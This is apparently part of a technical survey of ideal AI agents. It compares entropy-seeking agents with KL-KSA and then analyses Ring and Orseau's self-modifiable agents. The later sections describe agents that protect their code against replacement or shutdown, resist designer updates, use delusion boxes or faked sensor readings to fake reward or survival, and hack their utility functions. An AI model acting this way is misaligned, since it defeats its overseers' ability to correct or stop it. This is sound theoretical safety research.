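In the room with three switches, each observation that the agent could not predict also ruled out half of the remaining arrangements, so the agent gained knowledge by collecting improbable observations. This doesn't hold for random events. A fair coin toss is as hard to predict as the position of a switch, but its result doesn't help the agent predict anything else. The knowledge-seeking agents of 2011 value the toss and the switch equally, whereas KL-KSA, which Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2013, values only the switch.

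### Two ways to value the improbable

Orseau's work of 2011 contains two utility functions, and later papers name the agents that use them "Square" and "Shannon":

Square agent: u(h) = −ρ(h)

Shannon agent: u(h) = −log₂ ρ(h)

The Square agent is the one that looked at the switches. The Shannon agent takes the logarithm of the same probability, which turns it into a number of bits. The names come from what each agent expects to get from its next observation. If ρ(o) is the probability that the mixture gives to the observation o, the averages are:

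Square agent: −Σₒ ρ(o)²

Shannon agent: −Σₒ ρ(o) · log₂ ρ(o)

The first average contains squared probabilities, and the second is Claude Shannon's formula for entropy. Both are highest when the observation is as unpredictable as possible, so researchers also call these agents entropy-seeking.

The agents differ in how much they value extreme rarity. Lowering an observation's probability from 1 to 1/2 raises the Square agent's utility by 1/2 and the Shannon agent's by 1 bit. Lowering it from 1/2 to 1/1,000 adds slightly less than another 1/2 for the Square agent and about 9 more bits for the Shannon agent. Even rarer observations add almost nothing to the Square agent's utility, but the Shannon agent's has no upper limit.

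Logarithms also make the Shannon agent's utility a sum over observations, because the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its observations. Each of the three switches contributes 1 bit, for a total of 3 bits.

### A guarantee for worlds without chance

Orseau proved that, for a class of horizon functions, the knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. This means that the gap between the utility the agent can expect from its own behavior and the most that any behavior could bring from the same point on shrinks to zero. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average gap over time to shrink to zero, so the agent may still have occasional bad stretches.

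AIXI has no such guarantee. According to a theorem that Aslanides quotes, its expected reward in some environments stays 1/2 below the best possible forever, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI eventually sticks with its current behavior because it calculates that exploring further would probably lose more reward than it gains. A knowledge-seeking agent never faces this tradeoff, because it gives up nothing by exploring.

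Determinism limits how many improbable observations the agent can make. If every environment is deterministic, the mixture gives the next observation a probability below one only when the remaining environments disagree about it. Whatever the agent then sees rules out at least one of them. The prior weight of the true environment limits how much information the agent can collect this way, just as it limited the prediction-seeker's mistakes, so the Shannon agent can't collect more than 20 bits in its lifetime from a world with a 20-bit program. Once part of that world has become predictable, the agent gets nothing more from it and has to look elsewhere.

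The theorem's restriction on the horizon makes sense, because an agent that values only what it will know five steps from now may forever put off looking at the switches.

The Shannon agent also needs probabilities that add up to 1, but the universal prior's do not, because some programs stop printing and the prior assigns no probability to the silence that follows. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show how this can mislead the agent. In their example, there are two equally likely environments and two actions, here called pressing a button and waiting. If the agent presses, it has a 0.1 chance of seeing anything before the world ends, and what it sees is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. If it waits, it has a 0.5 chance in either environment of seeing a 0.

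The agent can learn which environment it is in only by pressing. The mixture gives each of the two results of pressing a probability of 0.05, so the entropy formula yields 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20, or about 0.43. For waiting, it yields 0.5 × log₂ 2, or 0.5. Because this value is higher, the agent waits and learns nothing.

Dividing by the total probability of seeing anything fixes this. Each result of pressing then has a probability of 1/2, so pressing is worth 1 bit. Waiting is worth 0 bits because its result is certain.

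### The detuned television

No rescaling helps with real randomness. Suppose the room with the switches also contains a television tuned to no station, and each look at the screen shows one of 256 equally likely patterns. The agent knows this, and each pattern is independent of the others and of the switches.

Each pattern has a probability of 1/256, so a look at the screen is worth 8 bits to the Shannon agent. A look at a switch is worth 1 bit, and only the first time. The Square agent also chooses the screen, because −1/256 is better than −1/2. Neither agent ever looks at the switches, so after a thousand looks at the screen, both still consider all eight arrangements equally likely.

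Orseau conceded in the interview with Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent could become addicted to noise and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", and that one could well regard this as self-delusion. The concession weakens the case for replacing reward with knowledge. The delusion box was supposed to be useless to a knowledge-seeking agent, but this agent doesn't need a box, because it can become addicted to any source of noise. Orseau's argument that an agent can't fake knowledge may be correct, but the 2011 utility functions measure improbability rather than knowledge.

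Curiosity researchers had met the same problem. A University of Oxford lecture handout on curiosity and knowledge describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2010 example of an agent whose camera sees a screen of white noise. The signal is rich in information in Shannon's sense because it is incompressible. If curiosity were just a drive to consume information, the agent should find the screen fascinating.

### Counting changes in belief

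Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, moved the measurement from the observation to the agent's beliefs. Their agent, KL-KSA, takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Its utility at each step is its information gain:

u = (entropy of its beliefs before the observation) − (entropy of its beliefs after it)

The agent's beliefs are the weights it gives to environments, so it gets utility from becoming less uncertain about which environment it is in. Seeing a pattern of static doesn't change those weights, so the agent gets no utility from it.

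To choose an action, the agent needs the average gain over all the observations that might follow. Let w(ν) be the agent's current weight for an environment ν, and ν(o) the probability that ν gives to the observation o. The mixture's probability ρ(o) is the average of ν(o) over all environments by weight. After seeing o, the agent changes its weights by the usual rule:

w(ν | o) = w(ν) · ν(o) / ρ(o)

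An agent can't expect its beliefs to shift in a particular direction, since it would then have shifted them already. The average of w(ν | o) over all observations is therefore w(ν), and this lets us write the average drop in entropy as:

expected gain = Σₒ ρ(o) · Σ_ν w(ν | o) · log₂ [w(ν | o) / w(ν)]

By the updating rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals ν(o)/ρ(o), and ρ(o) · w(ν | o) equals w(ν) · ν(o). After both substitutions, the formula becomes:

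expected gain = Σ_ν w(ν) · Σₒ ν(o) · log₂ [ν(o) / ρ(o)] = Σ_ν w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ρ)

KL(ν ‖ ρ) is the divergence of environment ν's prediction from the mixture ρ's. The expected gain is the average of these divergences, weighted by how strongly the agent believes in each environment. If all the environments make the same prediction, the mixture makes it too, so every divergence is 0, even if the shared prediction is that anything could happen.

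The entropy that the Shannon agent maximizes contains the same quantity plus another:

entropy of the next observation = Σ_ν w(ν) · (entropy of ν's own prediction) + Σ_ν w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ρ)

The first sum is noise, the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew exactly which environment it was in. The second sum is the expected information gain. In a deterministic world the first sum is 0, so the Shannon agent and KL-KSA maximize the same quantity. In a world with randomness, the Shannon agent maximizes the total, while KL-KSA maximizes only the second sum.

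### Three coins

Three coins show the difference. The agent knows the first is fair. It knows the second always lands on the same side, but not which side. It knows the third lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and it considers the two rates equally likely. For each coin, the mixture gives heads probability 1/2.

| Coin | Square agent's expected utility | Shannon agent's expected utility | KL-KSA's expected gain |
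|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | −1/2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always heads or always tails | −1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Heads 90% or 10% of the time | −1/2 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

The entropy-seeking agents can't distinguish the coins, because they use only the mixture's probabilities, and those are identical.

For the fair coin, there is only one environment to believe in. Its prediction is the mixture's prediction, so the divergence is 0. For the coin that always lands on the same side, each environment gives one result a probability of 1 where the mixture gives it 1/2. The divergence is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, and one toss settles the question. For the coin with a bias of 90% or 10%, the divergence is the same for both environments:

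0.9 · log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂ (0.1/0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

The remaining 0.47 bits of the toss's entropy are noise.

The expected gain falls as the agent keeps tossing the biased coin. If the first toss is heads, the agent becomes 90% sure that the coin favors heads, and the expected gain from a second toss is about 0.21 bits. Before any tosses, the agent would expect to gain about 0.12 bits from the third. However often it tosses this coin, it can't expect to gain more than 1 bit in total, because it started with only 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin.

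If the agent can also toss the fair coin, the two kinds of agent disagree. To the Shannon agent, another toss of the biased coin is worth about 0.68 bits, so it switches to the fair coin, which is always worth 1 bit, and stays there. KL-KSA expects 0.21 bits from the biased coin and nothing from the fair one, so it stays with the biased coin. If it had a second biased coin that it had never tossed, it would switch to that, because the first toss of a new coin is worth 0.53 bits. Orseau likewise told Muehlhauser, with some hesitation, that he expected the new agent not to concentrate on one source of information for too long, and that it might explore elsewhere before coming back.

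A single observation can lower KL-KSA's utility. If the agent is 90% sure that the coin favors heads and then sees tails, it goes back to considering both biases equally likely. The entropy of its beliefs rises from 0.47 bits to 1, so its utility for that step is −0.53, even though it has just learned that it was too confident. We could instead score the toss by the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, which is never negative and is about 0.74 bits here. The two scores have the same average over heads and tails, about 0.21 bits, so the agent would make the same choices with either one.

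### Learning about actions it never takes

Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA eventually predicts even what would follow from actions it never chooses. AIXI learns to predict only what follows from its own behavior, so it may never find out what the right lever does.

To see why KL-KSA does better, suppose the agent starts with 20 bits of uncertainty about its environment and gives slightly less weight to information that arrives later, so it has no reason to delay.

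The expected gain at each step is the expected drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the expected gains over the agent's whole life add up to at most 20 bits, and the gain it can still expect must shrink toward zero.

At every step, the agent follows the plan with the highest expected gain. When that gain is close to zero, the expected gain of every other plan must be too.

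A plan's expected gain is a weighted average of nonnegative divergences. The weight of the true environment does not shrink to zero, so the average can approach zero only if the mixture's predictions for that plan approach the true environment's. When the expected gain of every plan is close to zero, the mixture is therefore nearly right about what would happen under every plan, including those the agent never follows.

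For AIXI, the argument fails at the second step. The plan with the highest expected reward can teach the agent far less than another plan would, so if the agent meets no surprises on the first plan, we can't infer anything about what it would learn from the other.

Despite this result, KL-KSA may never become certain which environment it is in, though it can learn to predict the outcome of any plan within its horizon. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can rule it out, and there is always a similar hypothesis with a later date.

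The agent also learns only about plans it could still follow. If it took the left fork of a road long ago and can't go back, it may never learn what lay to the right. Asymptotic optimality has the same limitation. Aslanides states that KL-KSA is asymptotically optimal by its own measure in environments with randomness. But an agent locked in an empty cell is also asymptotically optimal, since nothing it could do there would teach it anything, and it can predict the result of every action still open to it. The value of these guarantees therefore depends on whether the agent avoids such traps.

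### Noise and traps

Orseau and colleagues also show that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information. This follows from the formula if the agent knows that the noise is random. In practice the agent has to learn this, and it may watch television static for a while because the universal prior gives some weight to programs in which the static is a code.

That interest is limited, though. If the agent gives a probability of 1/1,000 to one particular sequence of patterns and otherwise expects pure static, its uncertainty about which of the two it will see is only about 0.01 bits. It can't expect to gain more than that by watching the screen, but it can gain 1 bit from each switch, so it looks at the switches first. One or two looks at the screen are then enough to tell whether it shows the sequence or static.

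The same reasoning answers Hibbard's objection about a delusion box that tosses coins. The output would be improbable, but once the agent knows that the box produces random output, all the environments it still considers possible assign the same probabilities to that output. KL-KSA would therefore gain no information from using the box this way, and it would be unable to observe the switches while doing so.

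What counts as noise depends on the environments the agent considers possible. If an agent has no hypothesis under which static is a code, it will treat the static as noise even if someone is broadcasting a message. The universal prior avoids this problem by including every computable hypothesis, but any agent people can build must use a much smaller set.

The third result of Orseau and colleagues is that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. For example, an agent with ten steps left in its horizon, which has not yet looked at the switches, might face a door to a locked cell containing only the detuned television. The Shannon agent would go in, because it would collect 8 bits per step there, and would then be unable to leave. KL-KSA would stay out, because it would gain nothing in the cell and would lose the 3 bits that the switches offer.

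The agent avoids the cell because it would miss what it could learn outside. If it already knew everything about the room, staying outside would also be worth 0, and it would have no reason to prefer being inside or outside. This matters little in a complex world, where there is always more to find out.

The agent may also enter a trap that it doesn't recognize. Suppose it thinks the door is equally likely to lead to the cell or to a library. Going through the door would reveal which, a gain of 1 bit, and the library would offer much more. If the library holds enough information, the agent accepts an even chance of being locked up forever. So although the agent places no value on what happens inside a trap, it isn't necessarily cautious about doors that might lead to one. Whether avoiding traps protects anyone other than the agent is a separate question.

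### When the uncertainty is infinite

The argument about untaken actions began with an agent that had 20 bits of uncertainty, but under the universal prior, the agent's initial uncertainty is infinite.

A prior can have infinite entropy even though its weights add up to 1. For example, environments can be divided into groups, with 2 in the first, 4 in the second and 2^k in the k-th. The k-th group gets a total weight proportional to 1/k², split equally among its members. These weights have a finite sum, so they can be scaled to add up to 1. But identifying an environment within the k-th group takes k bits, so the average number of bits is proportional to the sum of k · 1/k², or 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit.

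An agent with such a prior and an unlimited horizon might be unable to choose between plans. If one plan brings 1 bit at every step forever and another brings 1 bit at every other step, both have infinite value. The agent then has no way to prefer the first plan, even though it would learn twice as fast that way.

Limiting the horizon solves this problem, because a finite number of observations can carry only a finite amount of information. With 256 possible observations, an agent can't gain more than 8 bits per step on average, or 80 bits in ten steps. Discounting works too. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the value of any plan is at most 8/0.01, or 800 bits.

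Discounting also makes the learning argument work. The infinite part of the entropy comes from a vast number of very improbable environments. Together they have little weight, and each can add only a limited amount to a plan's value, so they can't keep the value of an uninformative plan high forever.

### How hard the agents are to compute

Replacing reward with knowledge does not make the ideal agent computable. Leike and Hutter proved that, for both the Shannon agent and KL-KSA with finite horizons, and for any margin of error, some program can keep revising its choice of action and eventually settle on one whose value is within that margin of the best. But nobody can tell in general when the program has settled. Leike reached the same conclusion about AIXI.

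The proof starts with the universal prior ρ. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight whenever that program prints the history so far, h, so the running total approaches ρ(h) from below. Expected entropy and expected information gain are calculated from such quantities by addition, multiplication, division and logarithms, so a computer can gradually approach them too.

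When an agent compares two actions whose values are exactly equal, its estimates of those values may keep overtaking each other, and it could switch between the actions forever. An agent that accepts a small margin of error can stop switching once the estimates are close enough.

Leike and Hutter proved only a weaker result for an exactly optimal choice. A program that keeps revising its answer could settle on that choice if it had an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program will ever stop. They left open whether a program could do this without the oracle, but said they expected that it could not.

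They also used these approximations to build a reward-seeking agent that explores whenever its expected information gain is high enough, following a design by Lattimore.

For each possible observation it considers, a practical version of KL-KSA must compute the entropy of its resulting beliefs over all its hypotheses. According to Aslanides, the worst-case running time of his version grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, while the reward maximizer's grows only in proportion to that number.

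### Experiments in a maze

Besides proving theorems, Orseau and colleagues ran several toy experiments, in which KL-KSA behaved as they expected. The fullest comparison of the three agents was done with AIXIjs, first in Aslanides's 2016 master's thesis and then in the 2017 paper by Aslanides and colleagues.

The agents move through a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions or stand still, and it observes which of the four neighboring tiles are walls. One tile is a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent stands on it. The dispenser looks like an empty tile, so an agent can find it only by standing there and seeing a reward. The knowledge-seeking agents observe the reward but get no utility from the reward itself.

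Before each action, the program simulates 600 possible futures, up to six steps ahead, and picks the action that does best on average. Future utility counts 1% less with each step. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps and measured the share of reachable tiles it had visited.

He gave the agents two kinds of prior knowledge. In one version, an agent knows the layout of the maze and is uncertain only about which of the 100 tiles holds the dispenser. In the other, it knows neither the layout nor the number of dispensers and has separate beliefs about each tile. The table shows the average share of the maze each agent visited, with the standard deviation across runs.

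| Agent | Knows the layout, seeks one dispenser | Separate beliefs about each tile |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

KL-KSA explored the most in both versions. The difference is clearest when the agents have separate beliefs about each tile, because they then learn nothing about the rest of the maze from finding one dispenser. After 100 steps, KL-KSA had visited over 90% of the maze on average.

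When an agent knows the layout, the dispenser's location is the only thing it has to learn. Once KL-KSA finds the dispenser, it has nothing left to learn and wanders at random, so its lower score does not show a failure to seek knowledge. The Square and Shannon agents stay on the dispenser because its payouts are the only unpredictable thing left in the maze. Each payout is worth about 0.81 bits to the Shannon agent, although the agent learns nothing from it.

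In the version with a known layout, the Square and Shannon agents earned considerably more reward on average than the reward-maximizing agent. They stayed on the dispenser because they were attracted to its noise. But the reward maximizer should have stayed there too, and Aslanides had no good explanation for its poor result.

Some of the Shannon agent's weakness may come from the planning method. The planner must be given the highest and lowest possible utility in advance to balance its search. The Shannon agent's utility has no maximum, so Aslanides and colleagues had to choose one arbitrarily, and they warn that planning for this agent will be problematic in many environments. The Square agent avoids this problem because its utility always lies between −1 and 0, but it still explored less than KL-KSA.

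Aslanides also built a maze to reproduce the detuned television. A tile next to the starting point produces random observations, drawn from so many possibilities that each is less probable than anything else the agent expects to find. The Square and Shannon agents went to this tile and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored normally.

The 2017 paper shows a single run of KL-KSA with separate beliefs about each tile. The agent had found the dispenser by step 36. At step 172 it was still exploring and had not stayed at the dispenser to collect reward. By step 440 it had discovered over 90% of the maze. This run was much slower than the average in the thesis, so it is a better guide to the agent's behavior than to its usual speed of exploration. In the same paper, the reward maximizer effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps.

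At step 440, KL-KSA was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited. Each visit slightly improves its estimate of how often the tile pays out. This estimate can be any number between 0 and 1, so even in a small maze the agent can always make it more precise. But later visits add less information, and each doubling of the number of visits adds only about half a bit.

These experiments used a short horizon and deliberately added noise, so they mainly confirm that the agents behave as their definitions imply. The mazes had no doors that lock behind the agent, so the experiments did not test whether KL-KSA avoids traps when it can look only six steps ahead and cannot foresee any that are further away.

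## The survival agent and its likeness to the reward maximizer

The agents considered so far would keep reasoning perfectly even in a trap they could not escape, because their environment cannot change the program that chooses their actions. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau removed this protection by placing the agent's code in the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They asked how their four agents would behave under these conditions, and added a fifth, the survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its code as it is.

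### Code that the environment can rewrite

The agent's action now has three parts, and the observation has two:

action = (program d for the delusion box, action on the inner environment, proposed code c′)

observation = (output of the delusion box, actual code c)

The agent proposes the code that should choose its next action, but the environment determines what that code will be. It may install the proposed code, keep the old code or substitute something else. An external computer with unlimited speed then runs the resulting code, so the agent reasons as well as before unless its code changes.

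The original code, c₀, chooses the action a with the highest value:

v(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))]

Here h′ is the history after the action and the observation, w is the horizon's weight for that step, and c(h′) is the action that the new code will take. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later step, whereas this one assumes only that the code in place at each later step will determine the action.

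Suppose the left lever yields 0.4 and the right lever yields 1, but pulling right also replaces the agent's code with a program that never pulls a lever. Over five steps, pulling right every time has a value of 5 under AIXI's formula. It has a value of 1 under the new formula, because the replacement program pulls no levers after the first step. The best plan under the new formula is to pull left four times and then right once, which yields 2.6. The agent protects its code for four steps even though its utility function has no term for the code.

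In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied changes that an agent makes to itself. They call an agent "ignorant" if it plans as though its present code will always control its actions, and "realistic" if it plans with the code that will actually control them. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may wreck its own program by accident. They proved that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes.

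An environment that can read the agent's code can also treat one program differently from all others. Orseau and Ring (2012) note in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that for any reward-seeking agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent 1. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. The same argument applies to survival, since an environment could overwrite c₀ wherever it appears and leave every other program alone.

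### An agent that only has to last

The survival agent's utility function is:

u = 1 if c = c₀, and 0 otherwise

The survival agent has the same horizon as the reward maximizer, so it tries to maximize the number of steps within that horizon at which it has its original code.

The survival agent isn't always passive. Suppose the horizon is 100 steps, and at each step there is a 1% chance that something permanently overwrites the agent's code. If the agent does nothing, it can expect to survive about 63 steps. If it spends the first step investigating, at a 5% risk, and can then cut the danger to 0.1% per step, it can expect to survive about 90. With a horizon of five steps, it would do slightly better by not investigating (4.85 steps against 4.74). Ring and Orseau likewise expect the agent to explore as far as it safely can, because understanding its environment helps it plan around danger.

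Under this strict definition of survival, the agent loses as much utility by improving its code as by destroying it, because either way c no longer equals c₀. Orseau and Ring later described a looser version, set in a grid of cells that change by simple rules, like Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a block of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as one critical pattern, its "heart", lasts. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the agent must avoid them, but it can change the rest of itself. The environment, rather than an outside computer, carries out the agent's computations.

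*Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2012) raises the practical objection that a single agent with no special prior knowledge can't predict the state "dead", because it has never been dead, so only evolution acting on many agents could optimize survival directly. This claim is too strong for the ideal agent, whose prior already includes environments that rewrite code. The agent might see such an environment rewrite other programs, or temporarily rewrite the agent's own code. But it can't learn from a permanent change to its own code, so its estimate of that danger depends heavily on its prior.

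Evolution doesn't guarantee a good survival strategy either. *Artificial Id* (2026) describes simulated controllers selected only for persistence. In one world, they ended up pushing backward almost constantly, although a hand-built controller that steered by its sensors did better.

### Whether the agent could fake its survival

Ring and Orseau write that it "seems intuitively clear" that the survival agent will avoid the delusion box, because the agent values information about whatever might change its code and the box provides none. They don't make this claim one of their numbered statements, and their reason is incomplete. The reward maximizer also gets no information from the box, but uses it because the box can raise its utility.

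The survival agent can't raise its utility this way because the box alters only the first part of the observation. The environment returns the agent's code c separately, so the agent can't program the box to show it a false copy. Its resistance to self-delusion therefore comes partly from an assumption of the model, and a reward maximizer would also resist the box if the box couldn't alter its reward.

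A real machine would have to read its own code through some mechanism, and something could tamper with that mechanism. Orseau told Muehlhauser that future systems will probably face "a gigantic number of cracking and modification attempts". If the code reading passed through the delusion box, the result would depend on how long a faked reading lasts.

In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent has to send the box a new program at every step. Suppose the agent has a horizon of ten steps, and an attacker will overwrite its code at the first step unless it hides. If the agent programs the box to report c₀ and doesn't hide, it gets a utility of 1 at the first step. The attacker's code then chooses the next action, and the attacker has no reason to make it continue the deception, so the agent's total utility is 1. If the agent hides, the total is 10. The agent therefore has to protect its original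 code, because only that code will keep programming the box to report c₀.

If the agent could instead rewire the sensor once to always report c₀, it would get 10 whether or not it hid. It would then have no reason to protect itself, so a goal meant to help it survive could lead it to ignore its own destruction.

The value formula makes this worse, because it uses c both to score the step and to predict which code will act next. An agent that applied the formula to a false reading would also expect its original code to stay in control. Hibbard's approach of scoring an inferred model of the world offers a remedy, since the agent could score the code it believes is running instead of the code reported to it. The agent would then need an accurate model of its own hardware.

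Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, claim that survival can resist reward hacking in practice. They had language models write programs to free storage space on simulated computer networks, then trained the models on the successful attempts. They reason that data lasts longer when there is more room for backups, so a strategy that exploits the reward without helping the system persist will die out. But this argument holds only as long as free space is measured accurately, because the system selects programs by that measurement and instructs the model to look for space. If a program made the network report space that didn't exist, the system would keep that program for training.

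Ring and Orseau mention one exception to their prediction. If an environment would modify an agent for not using the delusion box, the optimal survival agent will use the box. For example, a guard might overwrite any program that watches him. This exception is hard to reconcile with their earlier assumption that nothing in the inner environment can read the box's program. However, the guard could still try to infer the program from the agent's code, which the environment can now read.

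### Giving up exploration for good

According to Statement 5, the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Ring and Orseau describe one with two actions. Action 1 leaves the agent's code intact. If the agent takes action 0, the environment deletes the code for one step and restores it at the next. The agent therefore loses one unit of utility each time it takes action 0, so the deletion works as a punishment, much as withholding reward might for AIXI.

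The argument refers to Orseau's technique from *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* instead of giving a new proof. Orseau used the technique against AIXI, and it applies to any fixed prior. Like AIXI, the survival agent stops exploring when it expects to lose more than it gains from another test.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that action 0 will delete it for a step, so testing that action loses 0.9 steps on average. The test is worthwhile only if it prevents a later loss, which can be at most 100 steps when the horizon is 100. The agent therefore tests only if it sees at least a 0.9% chance that action 1 will turn out to be dangerous and that the test would save it. Each safe step with action 1 rules out some of the hypotheses that predicted danger. Once the chance falls below 0.9%, the agent stops testing action 0 and learns nothing more about it that could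 change its mind.

If the environment is the one described, the agent loses nothing by this, because action 1 keeps its code safe forever. But another environment might behave the same way up to the agent's last test and differently afterward. Action 0 might then activate a shield that the agent never discovers, and action 1 might lead to permanent deletion a million steps later. Caution can therefore deprive a survival agent of information it needs to survive.

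### A reward maximizer with something to lose

An immortal reward maximizer with a working delusion box needs nothing else from the world. According to Statement 6, when its code can be modified, the optimal reward maximizer behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent.

In Ring and Orseau's proof, the only code that can replace the original is a "simpleton", a program that takes the same action at every step, sets the box to output a reward of 0, and proposes itself as the next code. The original code programs the box to give a reward of 1, since anything less would not be optimal. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is in control, so maximizing reward and preserving the code are the same task.

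The match is off by one step, however. The survival agent's utility depends on the code that the environment returns at the end of a step, whereas the reward depends on the code that acted during it. Suppose the environment installs the simpleton at the end of step 3:

| Step | Code that acts | Reward | Code returned | Survival utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 1 | Original | 1 |
| 2 | Original | 1 | Original | 1 |
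| 3 | Original | 1 | Simpleton | 0 |
| 4 | Simpleton | 0 | Simpleton | 0 |

The reward maximizer gets 3 and the survival agent gets 2. Strictly, the reward maximizer behaves like a survival agent with a horizon one step shorter. This difference could change a decision about the last step but hardly matters when the horizon is long.

The other conditions matter more. Some of them are explicit in the proof, and others are built into the model.

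| Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The agent already knows its true environment. | It might not know about the box or about the threats to its code. |
| Only the simpleton can replace the original code. | The agent could accept a replacement that kept the reward at 1, which a survival agent would refuse. |
| The box can raise the reward and let all other information through. | The agent would have to choose between reward and watching for danger. |
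| The box needs a new program at every step. | The reward could stay at 1 after the code was gone, so the agent would have no reason to guard it. |
| Both agents have the same horizon. | A short-sighted reward maximizer would ignore threats that a far-sighted survival agent would prepare for. |

Ring and Orseau say that the argument "bears a more general meaning" and that real reward-seeking agents could behave precisely like survival agents under reasonable circumstances. They don't prove that agents that have to learn their environment will end up behaving the same way, but they think it is a reasonable assumption. The second condition is the hardest to accept, because people who replace a program usually install a better version, not a simpleton. A reward maximizer might accept a faster version of itself that would go on using the box, but it would resist an update that disconnected the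 box, which is the update its designers would most want to make.

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar result without a delusion box. They consider a "hedonistic" agent, which scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have at that moment. In their example, an agent meant to win at chess finds a bug that lets it change its utility function to one that always returns 1. It then has perfect utility and only has to keep anyone from changing the function back. They warn that such an agent could be hard to stop and compare it to a computer virus, which they call a very simple survival agent.

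But they add that the agent might not care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open which will happen. A function that returns 1 for every future gives the agent no reason to prefer the futures in which it survives. It becomes a survival agent only if destruction would stop the utility from counting. The simpleton does this in Statement 6 by setting the reward to 0. The survival agent's likeness to the reward maximizer therefore depends on the value the agent assigns to the time after its code is gone.

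### Goals that need a blindfold

The box usually blinds the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, so they can't watch for threats while using it. Ring and Orseau see two likely outcomes for the goal-seeker. It may first make itself safe, which it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box long enough to fake success. Or it may pursue its goal honestly. If the honest route is dangerous, the agent may prefer the box.

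The goal-seeker is less likely to prepare carefully than this suggests, because its horizon halves the value of success with each step of delay. Spending a step on finding shelter is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the agent's chance of finishing, so an agent that already has a 60% chance of completing its fake would never spend that step. Once the agent has succeeded, it has no reason to protect its code.

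Ring and Orseau use a different simpleton for the prediction-seeker, which makes the box pass everything through unchanged. An agent that became this simpleton would face the full complexity of the world and make many wrong predictions, so the prediction-seeker has a reason to stay as it is. They say it faces a "cruel dilemma" between watching for threats and predicting perfectly.

How often the agent looks depends on how dangerous its world is. For example, an agent might have a horizon of 100 steps and predict nothing correctly once its code has changed. If it stays blind and the risk of such a change is 1% per step, it can expect about 63 correct predictions. If it looks at one step in ten, gets each of those predictions wrong, and so cuts the risk to 0.1%, it can expect about 86. But if the risk to a blind agent is only 0.1% and looking at one step in ten would remove it, the agent can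 expect about 95 correct predictions by staying blind and 90 by looking. It would then accept a small chance of destruction in order to predict perfectly, which a survival agent would not do.

The optimal version of this agent avoids the dilemma because it plans with full knowledge of its environment and doesn't need to observe it. Ring and Orseau can therefore say that it behaves much like the optimal survival agent, while the learning version still faces the dilemma.

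### Why the knowledge-seeker is not a survival agent

The knowledge-seeker also has a reason to guard its code, because a simpleton would not choose informative actions. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make the knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous", but in Statement 7 they claim it can't be reduced to a survival agent.

Their argument uses the simpler surprise-seeking agent, which gets utility only from wrong predictions. They assume that an agent whose code has changed receives only a predictable 0, so a surprise shows that the code is intact. But the agent's code can be intact without the agent being surprised, so its utility is not the same as survival. (The paper mistakenly reverses the two logical arrows, but the explanation beside them is clear.) The reward maximizer differs because its box can supply a reward at every step while its code is intact.

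This argument has a gap, because two agents can have different utility functions and still always act alike. An example can fill it. Suppose an agent can stay in a sealed cell, where it is perfectly safe and sees nothing new, or walk down a corridor with a new switch to inspect at every step and a 1% chance per step of losing its code. Over ten steps, the survival agent expects 10 units of utility in the cell and about 9.5 in the corridor, so it stays in the cell. The knowledge-seeker takes the corridor, because it would learn nothing in the cell and each new switch halves the probability of its history.

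The knowledge-seeker therefore values its code only for the knowledge the code can still gather. It may protect itself very carefully in a world with a lot left to discover, but it won't give up all discovery to stay safe.

### Ring and Orseau's case for the knowledge-seeker

Ring and Orseau prefer the knowledge-seeker as a basis for artificial general intelligence partly because they conclude that the other three agents become "mere survival agents". That conclusion is too strong, because the goal-seeker may stop caring about survival once it has succeeded, and the prediction-seeker may give up some safety to blind itself. Even the reward maximizer is equivalent to a survival agent only under the conditions of Statement 6.

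The case for the knowledge-seeker is stronger when the environment can deceive the agent. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, consider an environment that can forge an agent's record of its past. The agent can detect a forgery if the record contains an action that it would not have taken, so the environment has to predict the agent's behavior to avoid detection. Reward maximizers and prediction-seekers can settle into routines that a computer can predict, and an environment can then alter their memories infinitely often undetected. The survival agent of Statement 5 also settles into a routine, so it is probably open to the same attack.

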